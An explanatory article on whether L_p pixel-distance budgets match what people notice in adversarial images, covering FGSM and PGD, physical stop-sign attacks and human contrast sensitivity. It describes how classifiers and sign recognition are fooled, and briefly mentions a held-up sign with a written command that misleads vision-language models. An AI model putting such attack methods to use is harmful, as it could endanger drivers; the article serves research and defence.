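# Whether L_p norm distances predict what people notice in adversarial images and altered traffic signs

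## Adversarial examples and L_p budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is typically a photograph. An image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign", labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, often with high confidence, while a person may see little or no difference. Researchers call the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images the perturbation. Work on such images began to grow quickly around 2014 and has since spread to objects in the street, especially traffic signs, which automated cars read through a camera.

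Most work on adversarial examples describes the size of a perturbation by a single number, an L_p norm, and treats any perturbation below a fixed limit, called the budget and written ε (epsilon), as one that people will not notice. Because the norm is calculated from pixel values, experiments with people are needed to test whether it predicts what they notice.

### The attacker's problem

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, give the usual formulation. Take an original image x₀ with true label y, and a trained classifier with parameters θ. The attacker looks for an image x that solves

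maximise ℓ(x, y, θ) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability. The function d measures the distance between the two images. Some researchers instead look for the smallest distance that produces a wrong label.

The limit on d stands in for a human observer. In an earlier version of the work, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen and colleagues describe an "inspector" who screens out suspicious items before they reach the classifier. The formula has no term for the inspector, so the choice of d and ε must account for human eyesight. According to the paper, this works only if there is a single p for which every original image has a threshold r, which may vary between images. A typical observer must see no difference when the p-norm of the perturbation is below r, and must see one when it is at r or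 above. This condition is demanding, because two perturbations of the same image that become just visible at different norms are enough to refute it for that p. Sen and colleagues went on to test it with human observers.

### The norms

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each of those numbers. For p of 1 or more, the L_p norm raises the absolute size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root of the sum. Nearly all studies of adversarial examples use one or more of four L_p measures, which the table gives for two perturbations of an imaginary image with only four values.

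| Norm | What it measures | (3, 0, −4, 0) | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | how many values changed | 2 | 4 |
| L_1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 16 |
| L_2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 8 |
| L_∞ | the largest single change | 4 | 4 |

L_0 and L_∞ need their own definitions. L_0 counts the values that changed. Strictly speaking, it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. L_∞ is the size of the largest change. The general formula approaches this value as p grows, because the largest change increasingly outweighs the others.

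Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on which of the four norms is used. The two perturbations in the table have the same L_∞ norm, and both fit within an L_∞ budget of 4, but the second has more than twice the L_1 norm of the first. A third perturbation, (0, 0, 7, 0), has the same L_1 norm as the first but exceeds the L_∞ budget.

### FGSM, PGD and a budget of 8/255

The oldest of the standard attacks comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value moved a little. The attacker then throws away the rates, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises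 the loss:

x = x₀ + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x₀).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such small steps can change an answer. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the values are on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting each value by 1/255 moves the sum by about 10.5.

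*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents projected gradient descent (PGD) as repeated FGSM with a smaller step and a correction. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, changes the pixel values, and moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, so the correction returns it to 108. Because the gradient can change as the image changes, recomputing it usually lets PGD find stronger adversarial examples than FGSM within the same budget.

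Sen and colleagues describe the budget in this example, an L_∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, as common practice. Papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1 write it as 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range. Under this limit, all 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image can independently rise or fall by up to 8 levels, which allows an L_2 length of about 4,140. Yet changing one colour value of one pixel by 9 levels exceeds the limit, even though the L_2 length of that change is only 9.

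### How norm budgets became the default

Goodfellow and colleagues based the early case for L_∞ on the precision of image data, with little reference to eyesight. Digital images often keep 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier's output should stay the same when every change is too small for the sensor or the file to record. In their best-known demonstration, on a photograph, ε matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The precision argument supports a budget of about one level, but not eight. For handwritten digits they used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, and defended it by noting that people can read such images without difficulty. That defense concerns legibility, and a reader may well make out the digit and see the perturbation too.

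L_p budgets also became common largely because they are convenient. With an L_∞ limit, the best perturbation of a linear model has a one-line formula, and the correction step in PGD amounts to clipping numbers. A fixed budget lets researchers compare models. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that training on adversarial examples cut one kind of network's error on FGSM images of digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and the two figures are comparable because both come from the same kind of attack with the same ε. Norms also make proofs possible. With randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over copies of the image with random noise added, researchers can prove that the answer stays the same for every perturbation below a certain L_2 length. A similar proof about changes that people do not notice would first need a computable definition of noticing.

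In a 2020 paper, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms as the distance. Of those 27, 20 per cent assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, 50 per cent used it because other papers had, and 30 per cent gave no reason. The survey found no paper among the 27 that had checked its norm against human observers. The sample is small, and Sen and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 32, so the percentages give only a rough picture of well-cited work up to 2019.

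Researchers still use L_p norms to represent imperceptibility, despite the criticism. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) define an adversarial example as a point inside a norm ball of radius ε. They tabulate about fifty attack methods by the distance each one uses, listing L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞. Their abstract describes the perturbations, without qualification, as imperceptible to human eyes. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues wrote that the L_p norm "is an imperceptibility measure for a (human) observer". They present this as uncontroversial background, and their own attack doesn't depend on it because it uses infrared light, which people cannot see. Other distances, such as structural similarity, aim to match human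 vision more closely, but none has displaced the norms.

### From pixels to road signs

In the digital perturbations discussed so far, the attacker edits the numbers in an image file, and the classifier receives exactly those numbers. Someone who wants to mislead a car usually has no access to that file. They can only change the sign or the light falling on it, and the car's own camera then takes the picture. Researchers call this a physical attack. Yan and Yin's table lists about fifty methods and marks only two of them "yes" for physical attacks.

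Faint adversarial noise is hard to transfer from a digital image to a real road sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles: a camera may not register very small changes, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, distance and angle vary as the car approaches, and the attacker cannot control the background behind the sign. Earlier researchers had found that phone photographs of printed adversarial examples still fooled a classifier. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, point out that cameras have trouble capturing such noise at road distances.

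Attackers who alter physical objects in visible light have mostly stopped trying to make their changes faint and instead try to make noticeable changes look ordinary. Eykholt and colleagues call their perturbation "visible, but inconspicuous". Their method still uses an L_p norm as a penalty, balanced against success in fooling the classifier, but no one claims that the change is invisible below a fixed ε.

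Four physical attacks on stop signs recur in the experiments with drivers:

- RP2 (robust physical perturbations), by Eykholt and colleagues, looks like a handful of black and white stickers on the face of the sign, which its designers meant people to take for graffiti.
- ShadowAttack, by Zhong and colleagues, looks like a dark patch across part of the sign, as if something nearby were casting a shadow on it.
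- SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), which Lovisotto and colleagues published in 2021, is a pattern of light that a projector throws onto the sign and that vanishes when the projector goes off.
- FTE, short for the title of *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), is a sign with a computed pattern printed on it.

Researchers who design these attacks disagree about how noticeable the altered signs are. Eykholt and colleagues thought that graffiti-like marks could mislead a vehicle without making human operators suspicious. Zimmer and colleagues write that stickers, shadows and similar patches are often easy to spot because the patterns look unnatural, and that the light needed for a projector attack is far from stealthy. Jia and colleagues describe the versions of their attack that make a detector misread a sign as imperceptible, although they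 tested their printed patterns with a camera at distances of up to 30 metres. A pattern coarse enough for a camera to detect at that distance would presumably be visible to a driver who looked at the sign, but it is harder to guess whether the driver would look and find the pattern unusual.

### The driver as inspector

The driver's attention matters because many automated cars still depend on it. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the vehicle needs no human. At Level 3, the vehicle handles most of the driving, but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system fails or is about to fail.

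A system that misreads an altered stop sign may not detect a problem, so it may give the driver no warning. The driver then has only the few seconds of the approach to notice that the sign looks odd or that the car is not slowing down. In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that researchers should judge such attacks by their effect on the driver as well as on the vehicle's perception system. They tested the four stop-sign attacks in a virtual-reality drive, with FGSM noise as a non-physical baseline, and compared drivers' reactions with the image distances that attack papers report.

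## What "imperceptible" means, and the argument for using a norm

Researchers who compare drivers' reactions with image distances must first define "imperceptible". Ma and colleagues use it interchangeably with "inconspicuous" to describe an attack that can escape human notice. Some researchers mean that an observer could not tell the altered image from the original, and others mean only that the observer would still recognise what it shows. Still others do not require adversarial images to be imperceptible. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, quotes Elsayed and colleagues, who made adversarial images that fooled people as well as machines. That group points out that this would be impossible if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible by definition, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives.

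### Five meanings

The word covers at least five claims about an altered image or sign:

- Indistinguishable: an observer who sees it beside the original cannot tell the two apart.
- Undetectable: an observer who sees it without the original cannot say that anyone altered it.
- Recognisable: an observer still names the object correctly.
- Unsuspicious: an observer finds it natural and has no reason to suspect tampering.
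- Unnoticed on the road: a driver who is busy with traffic, and is not looking for alterations, passes it without seeing anything odd.

An indistinguishable sign normally meets the other four descriptions too, because people will treat it as they treat the ordinary sign, but a sign that meets those four may still be distinguishable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer "indistinguishable" to "imperceptible" because it makes the comparison with a starting image explicit. They add that whether an observer can tell the two images apart depends on how long the observer has to decide and whether the observer wants to find a difference.

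Each claim needs a different experiment. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered the colours or textures of photographs without any norm budget, then showed online workers each altered photograph with its original for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. Workers picked the altered picture 47.6 per cent of the time for one attack and 43.3 per cent for the other, while guessing would give 50 per cent. They could not reliably tell which picture had been changed, but they may have seen that the two differed. The result therefore bears on whether the alteration is detectable and leaves open whether the pictures are distinguishable.

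Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether objects stayed recognisable by asking separate groups of people to name what the original and the altered image showed. They did not ask directly how similar the images were, because images can be similar in many ways (two pictures might count as similar because both contain blue). If the groups disagreed, the images were certainly dissimilar, but if they agreed, the images were only probably similar. Sen and colleagues object that people may notice a small change in a normal-sized picture well before they would give the object another name.

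Noticing a change is also different from finding it suspicious. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a traffic cone whose shape hides it from a car's camera and laser sensor. The researchers placed it in driving scenes, along with an ordinary red cone and two broken ones, also red. Online workers with driving experience judged the adversarial cone no more suspicious than the ordinary one, and less suspicious than at least one of the broken ones. Harmless changes can therefore look more suspicious than adversarial ones. The naturalness study in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) allows for this by including cars with harmless painted designs alongside clean cars and cars with adversarial patterns.

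Ma and colleagues distinguish a driver's perceptual awareness, or seeing that a sign is abnormal, from responsive awareness, or taking over control before reaching it. A driver may notice that a stop sign is defaced but not take over, assuming that the car has read it.

### Four altered signs

Some of the five claims can be true of an alteration while others are false. The table shows which are likely to be true for a stop sign altered in four ways.

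| Claim | Faint noise over the whole sign | Sticker that resembles graffiti | Image shifted by a few pixels | Sign darkened by a shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Only if very faint | No | Nearly | No |
| Undetectable | Usually | No | Yes | Yes, if the shadow looks real |
| Recognisable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsuspicious | Yes, unless the grain shows | Disputed | Yes | Probably, if something nearby could cast it |
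| Unnoticed on the road | Probably | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |

Anyone can see the sticker and tell that somebody put it there, but people are used to graffiti. The shadow is just as visible, but an observer who takes it for a real one has no reason to think anyone tampered with the sign. The shift exists only in the camera's image, so a driver looking at the sign itself sees no change.

L_p norms sort the four cases differently. Only the faint noise fits an L_∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A shadow that halves the brightness of a white area might, for example, lower a pixel value from 240 to 120, a change fifteen times the budget. A black sticker on white lettering changes pixel values even more, but it might fit an L_0 budget because it covers few pixels.

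The shifted image has the largest norm distance from the original. A norm compares each pixel with the one in the same position in the original, so after a shift, light pixels are compared with dark ones along the edges. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. The animals look much as they did before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each photograph changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the usual limit is about 0.03.

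### The argument for a norm budget

Papers that use a norm budget for security seldom spell out why protection inside it should be enough. The reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. A harmful attack must go unnoticed by people.
2. People do not notice changes inside the budget.
3. People notice changes outside the budget.
4. Therefore, a classifier that answers correctly for every change inside the budget is safe from harmful attacks.

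Sharif and colleagues give the usual reason for premise 1, which is that once a person recognises an attack, ordinary measures can often stop it, as when airport staff detain someone in disguise. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, explain that researchers use a norm in place of the observer in premises 2 and 3 because a search for an adversarial example may query the classifier thousands of times, and nobody can ask a person at every step.

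The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. If harmful attacks must go unnoticed, and people notice everything outside the budget, then every harmful attack lies inside it. Premise 2 stops the defender from setting the budget too high, so together with premise 3 it requires the budget to end where people start to notice changes. With an L_∞ budget of 255, premise 3 would hold trivially, since no image lies outside the budget, but the classifier would have to give every possible image the same label.

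### Type I and type II mismatches

Sen and colleagues locate that edge with the just noticeable difference, or JND. Adding a pattern of changes v to an original image x₀ at increasing strength a gives a series of images x₀ + a·v. The JND is the point in the series where an average observer begins to see a difference from x₀. It can vary with the image and the pattern.

A type I mismatch is a change that exceeds the budget but that people do not notice. For example, Sen and colleagues changed the colours of a small rectangle at the centre of a cat photograph. The budget was 8 levels, but observers only began to notice the change at 35. Inception V3, a widely used image classifier, already classified the cat as a lynx at 20. Between 20 and 34 levels, the image is therefore misclassified and people do not notice the change, but it is outside the range that the defender has undertaken to protect.

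A type II mismatch is a change that people see even though it is within the budget. On a photograph of a panda, observers noticed FGSM noise once the largest change reached 4 levels, half of what the budget allows. Observers in both cases saw the original first and could return to it, so the figures measure distinguishability. Someone who had never seen the original panda photograph might not notice anything wrong until the noise was stronger.

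Type I mismatches refute premise 3, so the conclusion no longer follows. Type II mismatches refute premise 2. Sharif and colleagues make the same two points when they say that closeness in an L_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. The shifted and rotated photographs show that it is not necessary, because some of them look similar to the original but lie outside the threshold. To show that it is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues made images that stayed within thresholds like those of earlier papers, but whose changes were not just visible but severe enough that people often named the object wrongly.

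The paper qualifies this claim, and later citations could easily omit the qualification. An attack need not make visible changes just because the threshold permits them, so the adversarial images in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible. A lower threshold might also make closeness in the norm sufficient for imperceptibility, but attack algorithms might then fail to find any adversarial examples.

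The same problem arises with printed signs. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers wanted the signs for a test drive in the Negev desert to vary in how visible their alterations were. The L_1 and L_2 norms did not reflect this visibility, so the researchers also judged the signs by eye.

Type I mismatches leave a defender unprotected against some attacks. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models trained to withstand L_∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts that people barely notice. Salamati and colleagues had people pick the candidates that looked most like the original, and so found adversarial images that fooled networks trained for L_∞ robustness.

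With type II mismatches, the defender spends effort on attacks that an observer would catch anyway. Sharif and colleagues describe a worse possibility, that the defender teaches the network a mistake. For example, a change inside the budget might turn a handwritten 3 into something that most people read as an 8, while the defender trains the network to keep answering "3". Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences also raise the error rate on unaltered pictures, which helps an attacker who submits such pictures until the classifier gets one wrong.

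A larger budget would cover more type I cases, but it would also include more changes that people notice at once. Gilmer and colleagues showed this problem using Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand L_∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered only background pixels a short distance from the strokes, leaving the digit clearly legible, and the attack succeeded every time. A budget large enough to include these altered images would also include genuine images of other digits, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust within it. Even a line drawn across the image at a random angle fooled the network, typically within six attempts and without knowledge of its internal workings.

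### Must a harmful attack go unnoticed?

A better distance could in principle fix premises 2 and 3, but no distance can make premise 1 true, because it is a claim about attackers.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Someone who pirates a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen as long as the fight is recognisable. A thief trying to fool a stolen phone's face recognition may have no human observer. People on a watchlist who want to get past cameras and guards need to look like real people with uncovered faces, but the guards have no undisguised face to compare, so the disguise only has to avoid suspicion.

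Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had introduced FGSM four years earlier. The paper describes the norm budget as a toy problem, which he and his co-authors had chosen because it would be easy to evaluate and because they hoped solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

Gilmer and colleagues say the stop sign is perhaps the most common example in papers that assume tiny changes. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection can scratch the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual system. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make self-driving cars safe where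 a sign is missing.

Later work supports the point that a change needn't be faint to fool a machine. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its computer scientists had cheaply and easily misled vehicles' sign recognition by putting multicoloured stickers on stop and speed-limit signs. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* reports on work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which someone holds up a sign with a carefully worded command, misleading models that interpret images and text together. The article doesn't present this as a danger to existing cars yet. Such a sign, if made from scratch, has no original to compare it with, so there is no perturbation for a norm to measure.

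These examples refute premise 1 as a general rule, but stealth may still help some attackers. A stop sign lying on the ground is missing for human drivers too, and anyone who passes can see that it needs replacing. A sign that people read normally and machines misread could stay up much longer. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less distinguishable change may give the attacker better deniability and more time before discovery. A sign that has to work for months must get past road crews, police officers and residents. Residents come closest to comparing it with the original, because they pass it every day and remember how it used to look.

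The other reason to make an attack stealthy is that a human supervisor might notice it. Borji rejects the argument that someone will notice and report a visible change, because nobody can police every input to a system that runs at scale and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. This is persuasive for a face-verification service that handles millions of pictures, but less so for a car at SAE Level 3, because the attack fails if the driver sees that the stop sign is wrong and brakes.

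How much protection this gives depends on the supervisor. Li, Gao and colleagues note in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* that earlier research found drivers often overestimated automated driving and were unaware that such attacks could defeat it. A driver who trusts the car that much might see a sticker clearly and do nothing, so the attacker may not need to hide it.

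The need for stealth therefore supports the narrower premise that some attackers must avoid alarming a driver for a few seconds, or passers-by for a few months. To avoid alarming a driver, an alteration must either look unsuspicious or go unnoticed on the road, and premise 3 is least plausible for such alterations. A driver may pay no attention to a graffiti-like sticker or a shadow, even though both lie far outside an L_∞ budget of 8. If "notice" instead means telling the sign apart from its original, premise 1 fails, because a driver at an unfamiliar intersection has never seen the original.

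## Why equal pixel distances can look different

A plain grey image of 300 by 300 pixels, with every pixel at level 128, can be altered in two ways that have the same L_2 norm but look very different. Making every pixel 4 levels brighter gives a norm of 4 × √90,000, or 1,200. Making a 10 by 10 square 120 levels darker, which turns it almost black, gives 120 × √100, which is also 1,200. Anyone would see the black square, but someone shown only the brightened copy would see a plain grey image.

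| Norm | Every pixel 4 levels brighter | 10 by 10 square 120 levels darker |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 90,000 | 100 |
| L_1 | 360,000 | 12,000 |
| L_2 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| L_∞ | 4 | 120 |

The brightening is thirty times larger than the square under L_1, but the square is thirty times larger under L_∞. L_∞ best matches what people see in this example, but one example doesn't show that it is the right norm in general. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced attacks for L_0, L_2 and L_∞, states that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity and declines to judge which is best.

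### Shuffled pixels and stripes

An L_p norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are, because neither a sum nor a maximum depends on the order of its terms. The hundred dark pixels of the square could be rearranged into scattered specks, a scratch one pixel wide or the outline of a letter, and the L_2 norm would still be 1,200 and the L_∞ norm 120. Whether a pixel gets lighter or darker also makes no difference, because the formula uses the absolute value of each change.

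Two perturbations can therefore have the same L_p norm for every p even though only one of them is visible. For example, two copies of the grey image could have vertical stripes that are alternately 4 levels lighter and 4 levels darker than the original. The stripes are 1 pixel wide in one copy and 30 pixels wide in the other. Every pixel in both copies has changed by exactly 4 levels, so both have the same norms as the uniform brightening in the table. From far enough away, the narrow stripes blend into an even grey while the wide ones remain visible.

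### Contrast sensitivity

Vision scientists have measured when such stripes disappear. They usually show observers a grating, a pattern of bars that shade smoothly from light to dark and back, and describe it by its contrast and spatial frequency. Contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance (the amount of light coming from a surface), divided by twice their average. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree of the observer's view. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which the observer can see the bars.

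Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*, measured their own contrast sensitivity by turning down the contrast of a grating until its bars were barely detectable. On a display two degrees wide, sensitivity was highest at about 4 cycles per degree. It fell for coarser bars and fell steeply for finer ones.

With about twenty observers and a much wider range of light levels, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, fitted a formula for the sensitivity S at frequency f:

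log₁₀ S = log₁₀ S_max − [(log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_max) / (0.5 × 2^b)]²

Here S_max is the highest sensitivity, f_max is the frequency at which it occurs, and b sets the width of the curve. For black-and-white patterns on a background of 200 candelas per square metre, about as bright as a white page on a monitor, the fitted S_max is 50.9, f_max is 1.6 cycles per degree and b is 0.95. The lowest visible contrast is then about 2.0 per cent at 1.6 cycles per degree and about 4.4 per cent at 6 cycles per degree. Part of that difference arises because the finer patterns also filled smaller patches, which are harder to see.

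Very fine bars are invisible even at high contrast. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured this limit by sliding a display towards and away from 18 observers. For black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, because a cycle needs at least two pixels.

At that distance, the one-pixel stripes have 47 cycles per degree, which is the limit of what an average observer can see even at strong contrast. The 30-pixel stripes have 1.6 cycles per degree, where the observer is most sensitive to contrast. On a display whose light output is proportional to pixel value, both sets of stripes have a contrast of (132 − 124) / 256, or 3.1 per cent. That is about one and a half times the threshold for the wide stripes and far below the threshold for the narrow ones, so the observer would see only the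 wide stripes. An ordinary screen would roughly double both contrasts, but the narrow stripes would still be invisible.

Campbell and Robson also found a large difference that observers could not see. They compared gratings of smooth bars with gratings of sharp-edged bars at the same spacing. A sharp-edged grating is the sum of a smooth grating at that spacing and a series of finer smooth gratings, the first of which has three times the frequency and a third of the contrast. At 8 cycles per degree, observers could tell the two patterns apart only when the smooth grating had about 40 times its threshold contrast, the lowest contrast at which it was visible. The first finer grating was then only beginning to show, although its contrast was about 13 times that threshold. For gratings that cover the same area, L_2 length is proportional to contrast, so a barely visible perturbation at 24 cycles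 per degree was about 13 times as long as a barely visible one at 8.

### Texture

Those thresholds apply to patterns on a blank background. A detailed background usually makes a faint pattern harder to see, an effect called masking. The same noise can be invisible in a photograph of gravel and visible on a clear sky. Borji similarly says that a small perturbation is easier to notice in a sketch because there is no texture behind it. The flat red and white areas of a stop sign also have little texture.

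Models of masking assume that the response to a pattern grows more slowly as contrast rises. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* gives the typical form as

response = c^2.4 / (z + c²),

where c is the output of a filter tuned to the pattern, and z is a constant that matters only near threshold. Well above threshold, the response is close to c^0.4. Adding a small extra contrast t to a background of contrast c then raises the response by about 0.4 × t / c^0.6. If the background has ten times the contrast, the same addition produces only a quarter of the effect. The norm of the perturbation is the same in both cases, because it is calculated after the original image has been subtracted.

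A very faint background can have the opposite effect. *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision* (1981) discusses earlier experiments in which observers detected an increase in the contrast of a barely visible pattern more easily than they detected the pattern on its own. The formula also allows for this, because the response rises faster than the contrast when contrast is low.

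Photographs are harder to model than gratings. Watson and Solomon (1997) warn that models built for a few simple patterns often offer little guidance on complex images. The calculation above shows how strong masking can be, but it is not enough on its own to set a safe budget for a particular photograph.

### Brightness and colour

The visibility of a change also depends on how bright the surface was before. Over a wide range of luminance, the smallest visible difference is roughly proportional to the background luminance. This relation is called Weber's law, and *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates it with grey patches on lighter and darker backgrounds. If light output is proportional to pixel value, a change of 4 levels is a 20 per cent change on a dark area at level 20 and a 2 per cent change on a light area at level 200. Ordinary image files reduce this mismatch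 by giving more of their 256 levels to dark tones, but if two areas differ tenfold in luminance, a change of one level is still proportionally almost three times as large in the darker area.

Weber's law does not hold in very dim or very bright light. In the measurements by Wuerger and colleagues, the lowest visible contrast for black-and-white patterns was about 13 per cent at 0.02 candelas per square metre, 2 per cent at 200, and nearly 4 per cent at 7,000. The brightest setting was meant to reflect outdoor light, so alterations to a sign might be slightly harder to see in full sun than a test on an office monitor would suggest. A sudden increase in light can also reduce perceived contrast. *Effects of Mean Luminance Changes on Human Contrast Perception* reports that when a screen became seven times brighter as a grating appeared, all three observers underestimated the grating's contrast.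 A driver leaving a tunnel might be affected similarly.

In a colour image, L_p norms weight changes in red, green and blue equally. But on a standard screen, green contributes about ten times as much to luminance as blue, so changing green by 8 levels affects brightness much more than changing blue by 8 levels. The distance at which a fine pattern blurs also depends on its colours. Ashraf and colleagues measured an average resolution limit of 89 pixels per degree for red-green patterns, almost as high as for black and white, but only 53 for yellow-violet.

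### Contours and attention

The hundred dark pixels from the opening example could also close the gap in a letter C and turn it into an O. The same pixels would look like dirt if they were scattered over the image. Borji objects that L_p norms treat all pixels the same, although pixels that form edges or belong to prominent regions matter more to people. There is a biological reason to expect edges to matter more. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* explains that, in the classical account, cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to small regions of contrast with a particular orientation, which can mark the borders of objects.

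Attention affects whether people look at something at all. The observers in Wuerger and colleagues' experiment knew that a pattern was present in one of four places, could move their eyes, and had as long as they liked. Measurements away from the centre of gaze also overstate how well people see in everyday conditions. *Towards Attention-aware Foveated Rendering* (2023) notes that the observers in such experiments keep their eyes still but concentrate hard on the place where the pattern will appear. A driver watching the car in front does not concentrate on the surroundings in this way. Ashraf and colleagues also found that resolution is poorer away from the centre of gaze, with a black-and-white limit 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees.

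Many experiments also let people compare an image with and without the pattern. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out that people can seldom do this in natural conditions. In change-blindness experiments, people can miss even a large difference between two pictures when a brief interruption or a distracting transition separates them, although the difference is obvious once they have found it.

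### Small shifts and rotations

The examples so far leave every object in its place. Moving an object can produce a much larger norm, as with the shifted photographs of a dog and a horse that Sharif and colleagues describe. In a 300 by 300 image whose left half is at level 28 and right half at level 228, moving the picture one pixel to the right changes one column of 300 pixels by 200 levels each. The L_2 norm of this change is 200 × √300, or about 3,460, almost three times that of the black square, and the L_∞ norm is 200.

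A small shift changes each pixel by roughly the length of the shift multiplied by how steeply brightness varies at that point. The worst case is a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide. Shifting it one pixel across the stripes swaps black and white at every pixel, which is the largest distance possible between two images of that size, yet the picture still shows the same stripes. Rotation has similar effects, which grow towards the edges of the picture because points far from the centre move further.

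*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) compared these effects with human thresholds. Observers saw an original photograph and a shifted, rotated or enlarged copy, and had to pick the copy. The threshold was the size of change at which they were right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated how large a change would bring the root mean square error (RMSE) to a level they counted as just visible. RMSE is the L_2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. They set the just-visible level using a separate experiment in which five observers had tried to pick out images with many kinds of distortion.

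| Change to the photograph | Human threshold | Threshold implied by RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, in degrees of the observer's view | 0.23 | 0.036 |
| Rotation, in degrees of turn | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| Enlargement | 3 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

RMSE predicts that people will notice a photograph has been rotated at about a nineteenth of the rotation they actually needed. The human figures are uncertain (3.6 plus or minus 1.5 for rotation), but not enough to explain this gap. RMSE can also underestimate what people notice. For small pictures of handwritten digits, it implied that people would miss an enlargement of almost 10 per cent, although they noticed about 3 per cent in photographs. SSIM and LPIPS, two measures intended to be closer to human vision, were similarly inaccurate for shifted and rotated photographs.

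### Minkowski pooling

None of this shows that the L_p formula is foreign to human vision. Vision scientists have used the same formula for decades to predict what people can detect, under the name Minkowski pooling. Quick (1974), in *A vector-magnitude model of contrast detection*, is an early source for it. If r₁ to r_n are the responses of n detectors in the visual system, the overall response is

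R = (|r₁|^m + |r₂|^m + … + |r_n|^m)^(1/m),

which is an L_p norm with m in place of p.

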